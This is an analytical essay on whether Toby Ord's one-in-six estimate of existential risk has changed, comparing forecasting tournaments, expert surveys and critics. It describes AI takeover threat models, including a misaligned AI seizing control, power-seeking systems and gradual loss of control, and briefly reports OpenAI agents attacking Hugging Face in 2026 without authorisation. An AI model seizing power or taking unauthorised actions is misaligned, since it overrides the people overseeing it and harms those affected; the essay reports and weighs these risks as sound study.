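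Matched cuts in chips would favor the country that has more of them. If the United States had ten million advanced chips and China had two million, destroying a million each would increase the American advantage from 5:1 to 9:1, so China would refuse. Cuts in proportion to each country's stock would be fairer, but each side would need to know how many chips the other had, which was the difficulty Ord's scheme was meant to avoid. Better software also lets developers do more with the same chips, so a fixed limit would become less effective every year.

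Ord doesn't claim to know where to set limits on AI. He mentions a ceiling on abilities, a limit on how fast they may improve each year, and a limit on how much computing power companies may use to automate their own research. He prefers limits on computing power because inspectors can measure it. For cases that are hard to define, he suggests that five judges could decide by majority vote.

A moratorium might also lead to a more intense race once it ended. Wiblin pointed out that factories would go on making chips during the ban, and that many companies might catch up with the leaders just below the limit. More competitors would then be ready to race, with far more computing power. Ord replied that governments could limit chip production too, since a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Wiblin said that would be difficult. Ord thinks a long moratorium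 might become easier to maintain as people got used to it and investors wrote off their losses.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He says American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, so the American lead is far too short and a deal with China is probably necessary. If solving the safety problems took only a few months, rules for American companies might be enough.

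Others fear that a halt would last forever. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on massive investment that would be hard to restart, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Ord would let later generations lift the ban, but that would help only if the science and industry had survived.

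A limit on the most powerful AI systems would not have to stop other AI development. Rodriguez and Cox describe "Plan A", one of the international deals that Lifland supports, under which only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s. This is slow only compared with the change its supporters expect without a deal.

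## How far did the total move, and why so little?

In his 2024 talk, Ord gave no new figures for the individual risks or for the total. He explained that he had rounded the old figures, "usually to the nearest factor of 10", and that none had moved far. "Still one in six" is therefore a weak inference. Even large changes in nuclear and climate risk would hardly affect the total, but the AI risk could have changed enough to alter the total substantially without changing its own rounded figure.

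"Up" and "mixed" are much vaguer than numbers. A risk that has gone up may have risen by a tenth or tripled.

### Which changes could move the total?

The risks in Ord's 2020 table combine to 17.85% if they are independent. Suppose the nuclear risk has since tripled, from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the climate risk has fallen by two thirds, from 0.1% to 0.033%. The first change adds 0.2 percentage points and the second removes 0.067, a net increase of 0.133. But in about 18% of futures another catastrophe happens anyway, so the total rises by only 0.133 × 0.82, or 0.11 points, to 17.96%.

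Those are about the largest changes that would leave both figures at 1 in 1,000 after rounding to a factor of ten. Ord's later remark that "mixed" might suit climate better makes almost no difference to the total, which would fall by only 0.08 percentage points if the climate risk disappeared.

AI matters far more. The chance of escaping every hazard except AI is 0.9128, so:

total = 1 − 0.9128 × (1 − AI risk)

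With an AI risk of 5%, for example, the total is 1 − (0.9128 × 0.95), or 13.3%. The table changes one row at a time and leaves the others at their 2020 values.

| Change | New total | Difference from 17.8%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk rises tenfold, to 1% | 18.6% | +0.7 |
| Engineered pandemic risk halves, to 1 in 60 | 16.4% | −1.4 |
| Engineered pandemic risk doubles, to 1 in 15 | 20.7% | +2.8 |
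| AI risk falls to 5% | 13.3% | −4.6 |
| AI risk rises to 15% | 22.4% | +4.6 |
| AI risk rises to 20% | 27.0% | +9.1 |

The nuclear risk would have to rise more than fiftyfold to raise the total as much as an increase in the AI risk from 10% to 15% would. Even if the AI risk fell to zero, the other risks in the table would still total 8.7%.

Ord gave clear verdicts on the two hazards that barely affect the total, and called the two that contribute most to it "mixed". A mixed verdict can result from large changes that cancel out. If racing between companies had raised the AI risk by half and better governance had then cut it by a third, it would still be 10%. If governance had cut it by only a fifth, it would be 12% and the total would be 19.7%. Ord didn't say how large he thought the opposing changes were, so his verdict is compatible with either result.

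### How much can rounding hide?

When Ord's book came out, a writer called MichaelA questioned its precision in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter replied with an explanation of the rounding. On a factor-of-ten scale, the nearest figures to 10% are 1% and 100%. The dividing lines are halfway between them in terms of multiplication:

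√(1% × 10%) ≈ 3.2%  and  √(10% × 100%) ≈ 32%

Any AI risk between 3.2% and 32% therefore rounds to one in ten. But Ord said "usually", and his table also includes risks of 1 in 30 and 1 in 50, so he sometimes used finer steps. These are the results for three possible scales, with every other row held fixed:

| Steps in the scale | AI risks that round to 1 in 10 | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1, 10, 100 | 3.2% to 32% | 12% to 38% |
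| 1 in 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 | 5.8% to 18% | 14% to 25% |
| 1 in 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 | 7.1% to 14% | 15% to 22% |

None of the three scales fits the whole table, since the 1 in 30 figures belong to the second and the 1 in 50 to the third. Ord probably didn't follow a strict rule, and he might well have noticed and mentioned a move from 10% to 25%. The ranges are based on the rounded figures alone and allow only the AI risk to vary. If the engineered pandemic risk can also vary across the range that rounds to 1 in 30 on the second scale (1.8% to 5.8%), the total could be anywhere from 13% to 27%.

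By ordinary rounding, a total risk of one in six means anything from 15.4% to 18.2% (1 in 6.5 to 1 in 5.5). If the other risks stay fixed, the AI risk must be between 7.3% and 10.4% for the total to fall in that range. If Ord raised his estimate of the chance of losing control of advanced AI from 20% to 21%, the AI risk would be 10.5% and the total 18.3%, which rounds to one in five. Nobody can estimate the chance of losing control that precisely, so it makes little sense to insist that the total is still one in six, or that it is now one in five.

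Rounding is a separate problem from the factor-of-three uncertainty that Ord admitted in the table's caption. If every row were wrong by that much in the same direction, the total would be about 6% or 47%. Ord can still be fairly sure that the nuclear risk has risen while being very unsure how large it is, just as bathroom scales that always read five kilograms too heavy will still show that you have gained two.

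MichaelA thought a factor of three was surprisingly confident for a subject like this, and that uncertainty about the order of magnitude might remain even after years of research. The commenter took the caption to describe how far new information might move Ord's beliefs. If that is right, Ord never expected even a lifetime of news to move his figures by much more than a factor of three, so it isn't surprising that they stayed within that range after about five years.

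### The hazards he left out

The four rows Ord revisited combine to 13.2%. The rows he left out come to 5.4%, nearly all of it from unforeseen risks (1 in 30) and other anthropogenic risks (1 in 50). If both of these had doubled since 2020, the total would be 22.3%. If both had halved, it would be 15.6%. Either change would move the total much more than the changes in nuclear and climate risk have.

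The 1 in 50 covers five kinds of danger, including inescapable dystopias and nanotechnology. As MichaelA pointed out, at least some must pose a much larger risk than nuclear war. The average is about 1 in 250, four times Ord's nuclear figure. Ord could have reassessed them in 2024 as he did the others. Dystopias were probably the most urgent, because AI could help a government watch its citizens and stay in power.

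Unforeseen risks are harder to reassess because nobody can follow developments in a danger that nobody has thought of, but the rate at which people discover new dangers is some evidence. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues in 2020 that people had found many of the known dangers within the last hundred years, and that he saw no particular sign that they were running out of new ones to find. Some dangers take a long time to find. In the 2025 interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* he said that 38 years passed between the first atomic bombs and the discovery, in about 1983, that nuclear winter might threaten humanity.

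When someone identifies a new danger, its share of the risk moves from the unforeseen category to a named one. The total should rise only if the danger is worse than Ord had allowed for. Mirror bacteria, which scientists warned about ten months after his talk, are a possible example. In 2020 they might have belonged under unforeseen risks, or under engineered pandemics, since people would have to make them. One such discovery in five years needn't change Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks, but several serious ones would suggest it was too low.

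### Progress that Ord already expected

Ord ended his talk hopefully. The United Nations had begun to treat existential risk as an explicit priority, one British prime minister had quoted his book in a speech there, and another had held a summit on AI. Ord hopes that humanity will reach what he calls existential security, in which institutions keep existential risk low. He thinks this will take decades, but that "things are moving in the right direction".

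Ord's one-in-six estimate already assumed a substantial response to the risks, so only progress beyond what he expected should lower it.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose that a strong response removes all the risk, that the risk is one in three without one, and that Ord gave a strong response a 50% chance in 2020. His total would be 16.7%. Suppose also that he then expected a 60% chance of encouraging signs by 2024, and that such signs would raise the chance of a strong response to 70%. Their absence would have to lower it to 20%, because the two possibilities, weighted by their likelihood, must average to his original 50% (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%).

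| By 2024 | Probability, as seen in 2020 | Chance of a strong response | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging signs | 60% | 70% | 10.0% |
| No such signs | 40% | 20% | 26.7% |

The new totals also average out to 16.7% (0.6 × 10.0% + 0.4 × 26.7%). If Ord had known in advance that the news would lower his estimate, he should have lowered it already. The more he expected the encouraging signs, the less they should change his estimate. If he had been 90% sure of seeing them, and not seeing them would still have left a 20% chance of a strong response, seeing them would have lowered his total only to 15.6%.

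The news surprised Ord in both directions. He called the new political attention to AI amazing, which suggests that it exceeded his expectations, but spending on future pandemics fell short of them. Ord may not have worked out the net effect himself, and nobody else can, because he never published a list of what he expected by 2024.

### A different hundred years

Ord's 2020 estimate covered the period until about 2120. A new hundred-year estimate made in 2024 would extend to 2124, leaving out four years that humanity has already survived and adding four at the end. Ord didn't say which period he meant when he compared the risks.

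If the risk were the same every year, moving the hundred-year window forward four years would not change the total. A total of 17.8% over a century is about 0.2% a year. After four safe years, the chance of a catastrophe before 2120 would be 17.2%, and adding the four years after 2120 would bring it back to 17.8%.

But Ord didn't think the risk was spread evenly over the century. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he did not really think catastrophes from AI or engineered pandemics could happen the following year, though they might well happen within a hundred years. If he was right, humanity was likely to survive the first four years, so surviving them is only slightly reassuring.

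The risk after 2120 is even less certain. Ord thinks the present dangerous period can last only a handful of centuries, because humanity will either bring the risks under control or succumb to one of them. If humanity has them under control by 2120, the extra years add almost nothing. The table shows some possibilities:

| How the risk is spread over time | Risk from 2024 to 2124 |
|---|---|
| Evenly | 17.8% |
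| None before 2024 and none after 2120 | 17.8% |
| None before 2024, and 0.2% a year after 2120 | 18.5% |
| 2 points before 2024 and none after 2120 | 16.2% |

In the last row, 15.8 of the original 17.8 points remain. Humanity has reached 2024 in only 98% of the futures that were possible in 2020, so the remaining risk is 15.8 divided by 0.98, or 16.2%. That case fits badly with Ord's remark that the largest risks were not imminent. Moving the window therefore probably left the total unchanged or raised it by less than a point. Even an increase that small could be several times the combined effect of the nuclear and climate changes in the earlier example.

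Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, so civilisation's survival to 2024 doesn't quite prove that the first four years passed without one. This matters mostly for slow processes such as climate change.

### Where do Ord's four AI dangers belong?

In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (November 2025), Ord described "about four main scenarios" for how AI could threaten humanity's future. The first, which his book concentrated on, is a takeover by an AI system whose goals conflict with ours.

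In the second, people use AI to seize power. A national leader might build armies of drones loyal to him personally. The head of an AI company might ask a superintelligent system how to take control of the country, perhaps by promoting a puppet politician. In the extreme case, this could lead to a world dictatorship.

The third is that AI helps people develop weapons that could cause human extinction, most obviously biological ones.

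The last danger is a gradual loss of control. Ord is mostly concerned here with AI systems that earn their own income and do people's jobs better than people can. Humans might get richer, but the AI systems would get richer faster, until they held most of the money and eventually most of the power.

The 2020 table has no row for AI as a whole, only one for "unaligned AI". Takeover clearly belongs there, but the other three are harder to place:

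| Danger | Most natural row in 2020 | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by AI | Unaligned AI, 1 in 10 | None |
| Seizure of power by people | Other anthropogenic risks, 1 in 50, as a dystopia | Unaligned AI, if Ord included misuse |
| AI-assisted weapons | Engineered pandemics, 1 in 30, if biological | Other or unforeseen risks, for new kinds of weapon |
| Gradual loss of control | Unaligned AI, if Ord included slow changes | Other anthropogenic risks, as a dystopia |

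The label fits the second danger particularly badly, because an AI system that faithfully helps a dictator may be aligned with the dictator, though not with everyone else.

Ord's book left the scope of his 1 in 10 estimate for AI unclear, so MichaelA set out three possible readings. The estimate might cover every kind of AI risk, it might cover only some, with the rest negligible, or it might cover only some, with substantial risks missing from the table. On the first reading, Ord's list of four dangers adds nothing to the total. On the third, the total was too low from the start. For example, if the 10% covered only takeover, and seizure of power and gradual loss of control each added an uncounted 3% (a figure invented for illustration), the total would be 22.7%.

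Ord also said in 2025 that he didn't know which of the four posed the most risk. That is hard to reconcile with a table that gives 10% to takeover alone and only 3.3% to all engineered pandemics. Either his views had changed, or the 10% had always covered more than takeover. If the 10% were split equally between takeover, seizure of power and gradual loss of control, each would get about 3.3%, the same as engineered pandemics, and he could say he didn't know which was largest without changing the table. He has not said that he meant this.

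The risks are also connected. Ord said that an AI system powerful enough to take over by itself could also do so on someone's behalf, so the first two risks probably rise together. He added that some attempts to reduce one risk make others worse. For instance, training AI systems to obey their owners could make them less likely to take over by themselves but more reliable as tools for a would-be dictator. This might lower the figure for unaligned AI and leave the total about the same.

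### Has Ord given a new figure since?

Ord doesn't appear to have published a revised figure since February 2024, for any single hazard or for the total. In May 2025 he said he wasn't sure whether his AI estimate had gone up or down. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* he said that AI posed the most risk at present, especially for this decade, but that nobody could know what the biggest risk would be in seventy years. AI was already the largest risk in his 2020 table, so this confirms the order of his estimates but doesn't indicate their size.

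He also said the case for existential risk from AI was "certainly less speculative now". His book had called it the most speculative case for any major risk. His main evidence was the 2023 statement about extinction that the heads of AI companies had signed. But he said that some bright people in the field still thought the risk was overblown, and that progress might stall because AI systems lacked some important ingredient of intelligence.

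A risk can become less speculative without becoming more likely. Someone who put the risk close to zero in 2020 because the evidence was thin should have raised their estimate a great deal by now. Ord had refused to start from a tiny probability and put the risk at 10%, so the same evidence should change his estimate much less.

The forecast that Ord gave Wiblin in July 2026, which implies a nearly 90% chance of transformative AI within a hundred years, updates only one of the two guesses behind his 10%. The AI risk also depends on the chance that humanity then loses control:

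| Chance of losing control, if AI arrives | AI risk, with a 90% chance of arrival | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 12.8% |
| 20%, as in 2020 | 18% | 25.1% |
| 30% | 27% | 33.4% |

To the nearest factor of ten, all three AI risks round to one in ten.

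## Did other forecasters and critics revise the figures differently?

Other people's forecasts don't show a clear rise or fall in existential risk since 2020. Hardly anyone has asked the same people the same question twice. In the surveys that come closest, researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner, but their typical estimate of the danger didn't change. Estimates differ much more between groups than over time. In 2022, two groups of forecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and 6%. One of Ord's critics thinks his estimate of nuclear risk is hundreds of thousands of times too high.

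Ord's one-in-six estimate covers any permanent loss of humanity's potential by about 2120. Most other forecasts stop at 2100 and cover only extinction, so a lower number doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster is less worried than Ord.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, between Ord's book and his talk and just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biology results, it had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting competitions. The other 80 were experts, some in a particular hazard and some in existential risk generally.

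Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. They also wrote down their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for the persuasive ones. Forecasts that run to 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted each other's forecasts and earned more the closer they came.

The table gives median forecasts, mostly from the comparison by Rose Hadshar and the institute. Extinction here means fewer than 5,000 people are left alive.

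| Cause | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts on that cause: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by about 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% | 3.3% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 16.7% |

Hadshar's comparison has no figure for climate change. Its biological figures are the least reliable, because only seven biology experts answered the final survey and the organisers kept the biological questions out of the team discussions for fear of spreading dangerous ideas.

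In *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares Ord's 16% with the tournament's extinction totals. The different end dates explain little of the gap. If Ord's risk were spread evenly over the century, it would be about 13% for the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The gap could owe more to Ord's total including outcomes other than extinction. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is more likely than extinction could accept his total and still put extinction at 6%.

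The tournament also asked about catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the superforecasters' was 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 20% mostly covers disasters that humanity would survive, so it doesn't show agreement with Ord's one in six.

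The choice of outcome matters a lot when comparing nuclear war with AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that the superforecasters saw a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and the experts 8%. The superforecasters considered nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill that many people, but AI five times as likely as nuclear war to kill practically everyone.

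Nuclear war is also the risk on which the forecasters come closest to Ord. The experts' 0.55% is over five times his figure, though it covers a narrower outcome. The superforecasters rated nuclear war about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, whereas Ord considered it only about a thirtieth as dangerous as engineered pathogens. His judgment that nuclear risk had gone up would therefore affect their total more than his own. If the nuclear risk tripled, the superforecasters' total would rise by about 15% of its value, and Ord's by only 1%.

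### How far should anyone trust these groups?

The experts were unrepresentative of their fields. The institute recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk, and about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out before the project ended. One commenter suspected that the experts willing to spend months on such an unusual project were more open than most to strange conclusions.

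Many of the other forecasters had probably read Ord. In the 2020 discussion of *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, one participant pointed out that if later estimates resembled Ord's, they might be evidence for his figures, or the forecasters might simply have copied him.

Participants were scored on how well they predicted other people's forecasts, and those who scored best gave lower risk estimates than the rest. Among AI experts, the median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 3%, but the top fifth, a group of five people, gave 0.24%. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored better because they were good at predicting one another, which may only show that they belong to a small community and talk to each other a lot.

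People find very small probabilities hard to express. When the institute surveyed the public, those who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower than those who answered in percentages. An institute employee thought this effect was smaller among tournament participants, since many already had settled views or were used to working with probabilities, but nobody had tested how much smaller.

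### Why did the two sides fail to persuade each other?

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in their paper on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), that four months of discussion and financial incentives did not materially change either side's views. The format may be partly to blame. Participants have described large teams of mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and waits of a week or more for a reply. One wanted to set up calls so that people could examine their assumptions.

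But better conversations might not have brought the forecasts much closer together. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. After weeks of discussion, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 0.1%, and the worried group's was still about 20%.

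Superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed in a survey after the tournament, when they were asked to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. AGI here means AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

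The superforecasters' 1% is roughly the counterpart of Ord's 20% chance of losing control of advanced AI once it exists, although it covers only extinction and only the first few decades after AGI arrives. So even if they had been certain that AGI was coming, most of their disagreement with Ord would have remained.

Their written arguments are consistent with this. The sceptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting them down. The other side replied that an AI could choose among many weapons, including some not yet invented, and might need to succeed only once. More progress on AI benchmarks wouldn't resolve this disagreement.

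### What the first results showed

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

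Taken alone, the Olympiad result would favour the experts' view of AI progress by 8.6 to 2.3. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely to be right should then be about 79% confident in the experts'. The other three AI results also favour the experts' view, but they are not independent evidence, since a single surprise about language models could explain them all.

The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected about half that. The actual figure was 0.01 million tonnes. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They may simply have expected faster technological progress in general, which was right for AI but wrong for climate technology.

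Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The institute also found no significant link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so the results so far don't show whose long-range estimates deserve more trust.

They do weaken one reason for the superforecasters' low AI figure, their doubt that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. The superforecasters' own conditional forecast suggests that someone who shared their other views but became sure of AGI by 2070 would put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 1%. That is more than double their original estimate but still far below the experts'.

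### Which forecasts show change over time?

The best repeated series on AI comes from AI Impacts, a research group that in 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the first survey and by 2060 in the second, but by 2047 in the third.

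AI Impacts also asked how likely such machines were to have an extremely bad long-run effect, on the scale of human extinction. The median answer was 5% in all three surveys. The question had no end date and was conditional on the machines being developed, so the 5% is not directly comparable to Ord's 10% for AI or his one in six.

Many researchers can be worried even when the median estimate hasn't changed. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing human extinction or something equally bad. Respondents also favor round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can stay the same while many of them become somewhat more concerned. Ord's figures are rounded too, so they can also miss small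 changes in concern.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, moved in the same direction as the surveys. In 2020, its median date for the first general AI system was roughly 2050. By the time of Ord's talk, it was in the early 2030s. Around the time of the tournament, its forecasters put the chance of AI reducing the human population by more than a tenth by 2100 at 3.99%, and the chance of extinction from AI at 1.9%. Both probabilities come from a single point in time, so they don't show whether the expected danger rose as the expected date came closer.

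Less evidence is available on nuclear war. In *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, another study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill at least ten million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. The study singled out tension between NATO and Russia, which fits Ord's account. Its estimates can't be compared with those from the 2022 tournament to measure a rise, because the thresholds and end dates differ.

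The apparent fall in expert estimates of total risk is misleading for a similar reason. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2008 survey in which specialists in global catastrophic risk put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 19%. In 2022, the tournament experts gave less than a third of that, 6%, for almost the same outcome and end date. But these were different people, and the 2008 survey was an informal one of conference delegates, so the two figures are not evidence that the risk fell by two-thirds.

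### The 2026 survey of safety leaders

In February 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism asked people attending its Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, both higher than Ord's one in six.

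Estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and half were between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more, which helps explain why the mean is so much higher than the median.

The respondents were not all estimating the same outcome. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans like today's remained. Ord's total would exclude a good future run by AI if humanity had fulfilled its potential by creating it, but would include a collapse of civilisation, which some respondents may have left out.

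The bigger problem is selection bias among the attendees. People who think these risks are tiny rarely spend their careers on them, and even fewer become leaders in the field. Suppose half the people who have studied the question put the risk at 5% and half at 45%, for an average of 25%. If the half with the higher estimate are four times as likely to attend the summit, the average among attendees is 37%.

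One critic of the survey also thought the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a cluster of ideas that represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that the event selected for such views but thought the critic had overstated how much the event's reading material influenced the answers.

So the 25% is good evidence that many people who work on these risks are very worried. It can't show that they have become more worried, because the published results include no earlier answers from the same people. The survey also asked when AGI would arrive, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2033. People who expected it sooner gave somewhat higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. As in the tournament, people with similar timelines for advanced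 AI can have very different expectations of what will happen after it arrives.

### Were Ord's starting assumptions wrong?

After Ord posted the transcript of his talk, a commenter asked whether he had also reconsidered the analysis behind his original numbers. The commenter recommended *Exaggerating the Risks*, a series of blog posts by David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. If Thorstad is right, working out what has changed since 2020 is less important than correcting Ord's starting estimates.

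On climate change, Thorstad argues that none of the proposed routes to existential catastrophe, such as heat stress, failed harvests or a runaway greenhouse effect, has enough scientific support to justify Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000. He draws on a 2022 report by the researcher John Halstead, who struggled to get the direct risk of extinction from climate change above 1 in 100,000. Ord had also found no convincing route to extinction. He kept the higher figure because he could not rule out something that scientists had missed, and because an unrecoverable collapse would also count as an existential catastrophe.

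If Halstead's number is about right for existential catastrophe as a whole, Ord's climate estimate was a hundred times too high. Correcting it would be a much larger change than any implied by his 2024 remarks on emissions or climate sensitivity, though it would hardly affect his one-in-six total.

Engineered pandemics matter more to the total, since Ord put the existential risk from them at 1 in 30. Thorstad argues that a pathogen able to end humanity would need an extremely unlikely combination of features. It would have to spread almost everywhere and kill almost everyone it infected, despite quarantines, treatments and the isolation of remote communities. Almost nobody with the skills to make one would want to, because states and most terrorists have aims that require some people to survive. Laboratory accidents and cheaper biotechnology make a terrible pandemic more likely, but they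 are much weaker evidence for one that nobody survives.

Similarly, many of the tournament's forecasters saw little strategic value in a weapon that an attacker can't aim, though some thought a country without nuclear weapons might want such a weapon as a deterrent. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that an extinction involving disease would most plausibly involve several pathogens, or a pathogen and some other disaster.

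Mirror bacteria are probably the best reply to Thorstad on biology. They might harm people, animals and plants without spreading from person to person, so quarantines and remote islands would give less protection. Scientists warned of them only after Ord's talk, which suggests that the reasons why known pathogens can't kill everyone may not cover every threat. But one hypothetical organism doesn't establish a figure as high as 1 in 30. If someone persuaded by Thorstad cut Ord's estimate of engineered pandemic risk to almost zero, the total risk would fall from 17.8% to about 15%.

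For AI, Thorstad concentrates on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who broke the argument into steps. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people will be able to build AI systems capable of planning and acting strategically by 2070, and an 80% chance that there will then be strong incentives to do so. He gave 40% to its being much harder to build systems that don't seek power than ones that do but still look attractive to use. Finally, he gave 65% to some of those systems seeking power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage:

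0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.135

He reached about 5% after two further steps, from that damage to the permanent disempowerment of humanity and from there to an existential catastrophe. He is one of the few people to have published a revision, raising his estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

Thorstad objects that Carlsmith's case for power-seeking shows only that power is useful for many goals, not that an AI system would actually pursue it, let alone on the scale needed to disempower everyone. In a separate paper, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad doubts that AI could improve itself fast enough to far surpass humans, because good ideas become harder to find and the slowest part of the research process limits the rest.

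Unauthorised action by AI systems has been harder to treat as purely theoretical since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, but Thorstad's question about scale is still open.

Ord replied to several comments under his transcript but not to the one about Thorstad, and he does not appear to have published a detailed answer since. In his review, ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions Thorstad's criticisms of the climate and pandemic figures and says it would be reasonable to see Ord's judgements as partly guesswork, which Ord might not dispute.

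Ord's discussion of climate sensitivity covered new evidence on how dangerous warming had been all along, so the complaint that he updated only on events is not entirely fair. But he didn't reconsider his general method, which is to start from an overall impression of the risk instead of a tiny probability. Most of his disagreement with Thorstad is about that starting point, which five years of news could not settle.

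### Can the chance of nuclear extinction be one in 170 billion?

Vasco Grilo, another commenter, said he no longer deferred to Ord. He estimated the annual chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about 6 in a trillion. He attributed to Ord an annual existential risk of 5 in a million and concluded that this was 843,000 times his own figure. Ord's 1 in 1,000 comes to about 10 in a million a year if spread evenly over a century, so the ratio is nearer 1.7 million.

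Grilo's estimate came from a model of nuclear winter in which he assumed a one-in-a-million chance of extinction even if the world could not produce enough calories. He defended such low numbers using the history of war. He took the share of the world's population that died in conflicts each year from 1400 to 2000 and fitted a curve to the 33 deadliest years. Extending the curve to the death of everyone gave an annual extinction risk from all kinds of conflict of 1.7 in ten billion.

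He also argued that extinction might not be an existential catastrophe, because another intelligent species would probably evolve before the Earth became uninhabitable. That is a separate question, because Ord's estimate concerns humanity's potential, which human extinction would end.

A commenter called Stephen asked how Grilo had allowed for the chance that his model was wrong. Suppose that someone is 99% confident in Grilo's model, which gives about 6 in ten billion over a century, and gives 1% weight to a model that agrees with Ord's 1 in 1,000:

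0.99 × 0.0000000006 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The combined risk is about 1 in 100,000, or about 17,000 times Grilo's figure, and nearly all of it comes from Ord's model, which this person thinks is probably wrong. The combined risk would stay within double Grilo's estimate only if the weight on Ord's model were below about one in 1.7 million.

Grilo replied that the weight a model deserves depends on what it predicts. In his view, past wars suggest a low starting probability of extinction, so a model that predicts a high risk should get very little weight. This principle is sound, because if every alarming claim got 1% weight, anyone could raise the estimated risk by inventing a more alarming model.

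But history gives little reason to dismiss this model. A risk of 1 in 100,000 a year implies a 99.4% chance of no extinction in 600 years, so humanity's survival from 1400 to 2000 is what the model predicts. Grilo has to assume that the pattern of deaths in smaller wars continues up to extinction. For most of those 600 years nobody had nuclear weapons, and no war in the data caused a nuclear winter.

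Linch, a commenter, doubted that so few data points could justify such confidence. *Homo sapiens* has existed for less than a million years, and Linch estimated that perhaps four billion species have ever existed. Even if someone were nearly certain that none had died out through conflict, that would give a risk of about one in four billion. Grilo thought this ignored what people know about human wars. By the same reasoning, he said, nobody could be very sure that a baby born in 2024 won't grow tall enough to reach the Sun.

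Linch replied that the confidence about height comes from knowing that bones and muscles could not support such a body, that there would not be enough food, and that nobody lives long enough to grow that tall. Someone who had only recorded heights to go on should be much less sure about extremes.

Linch illustrated this with a height of 242 centimetres. If men average 172 centimetres with a standard deviation of 8, a normal distribution gives a particular man about a one in a billion billion chance of growing that tall. But another commenter pointed out that several people born since 1980 have grown taller. The tallest people usually have a tumour that makes their bodies produce too much growth hormone, which can't be inferred from the heights of ordinary people. Nuclear weapons could make the deadliest wars different from ordinary wars in the same way.

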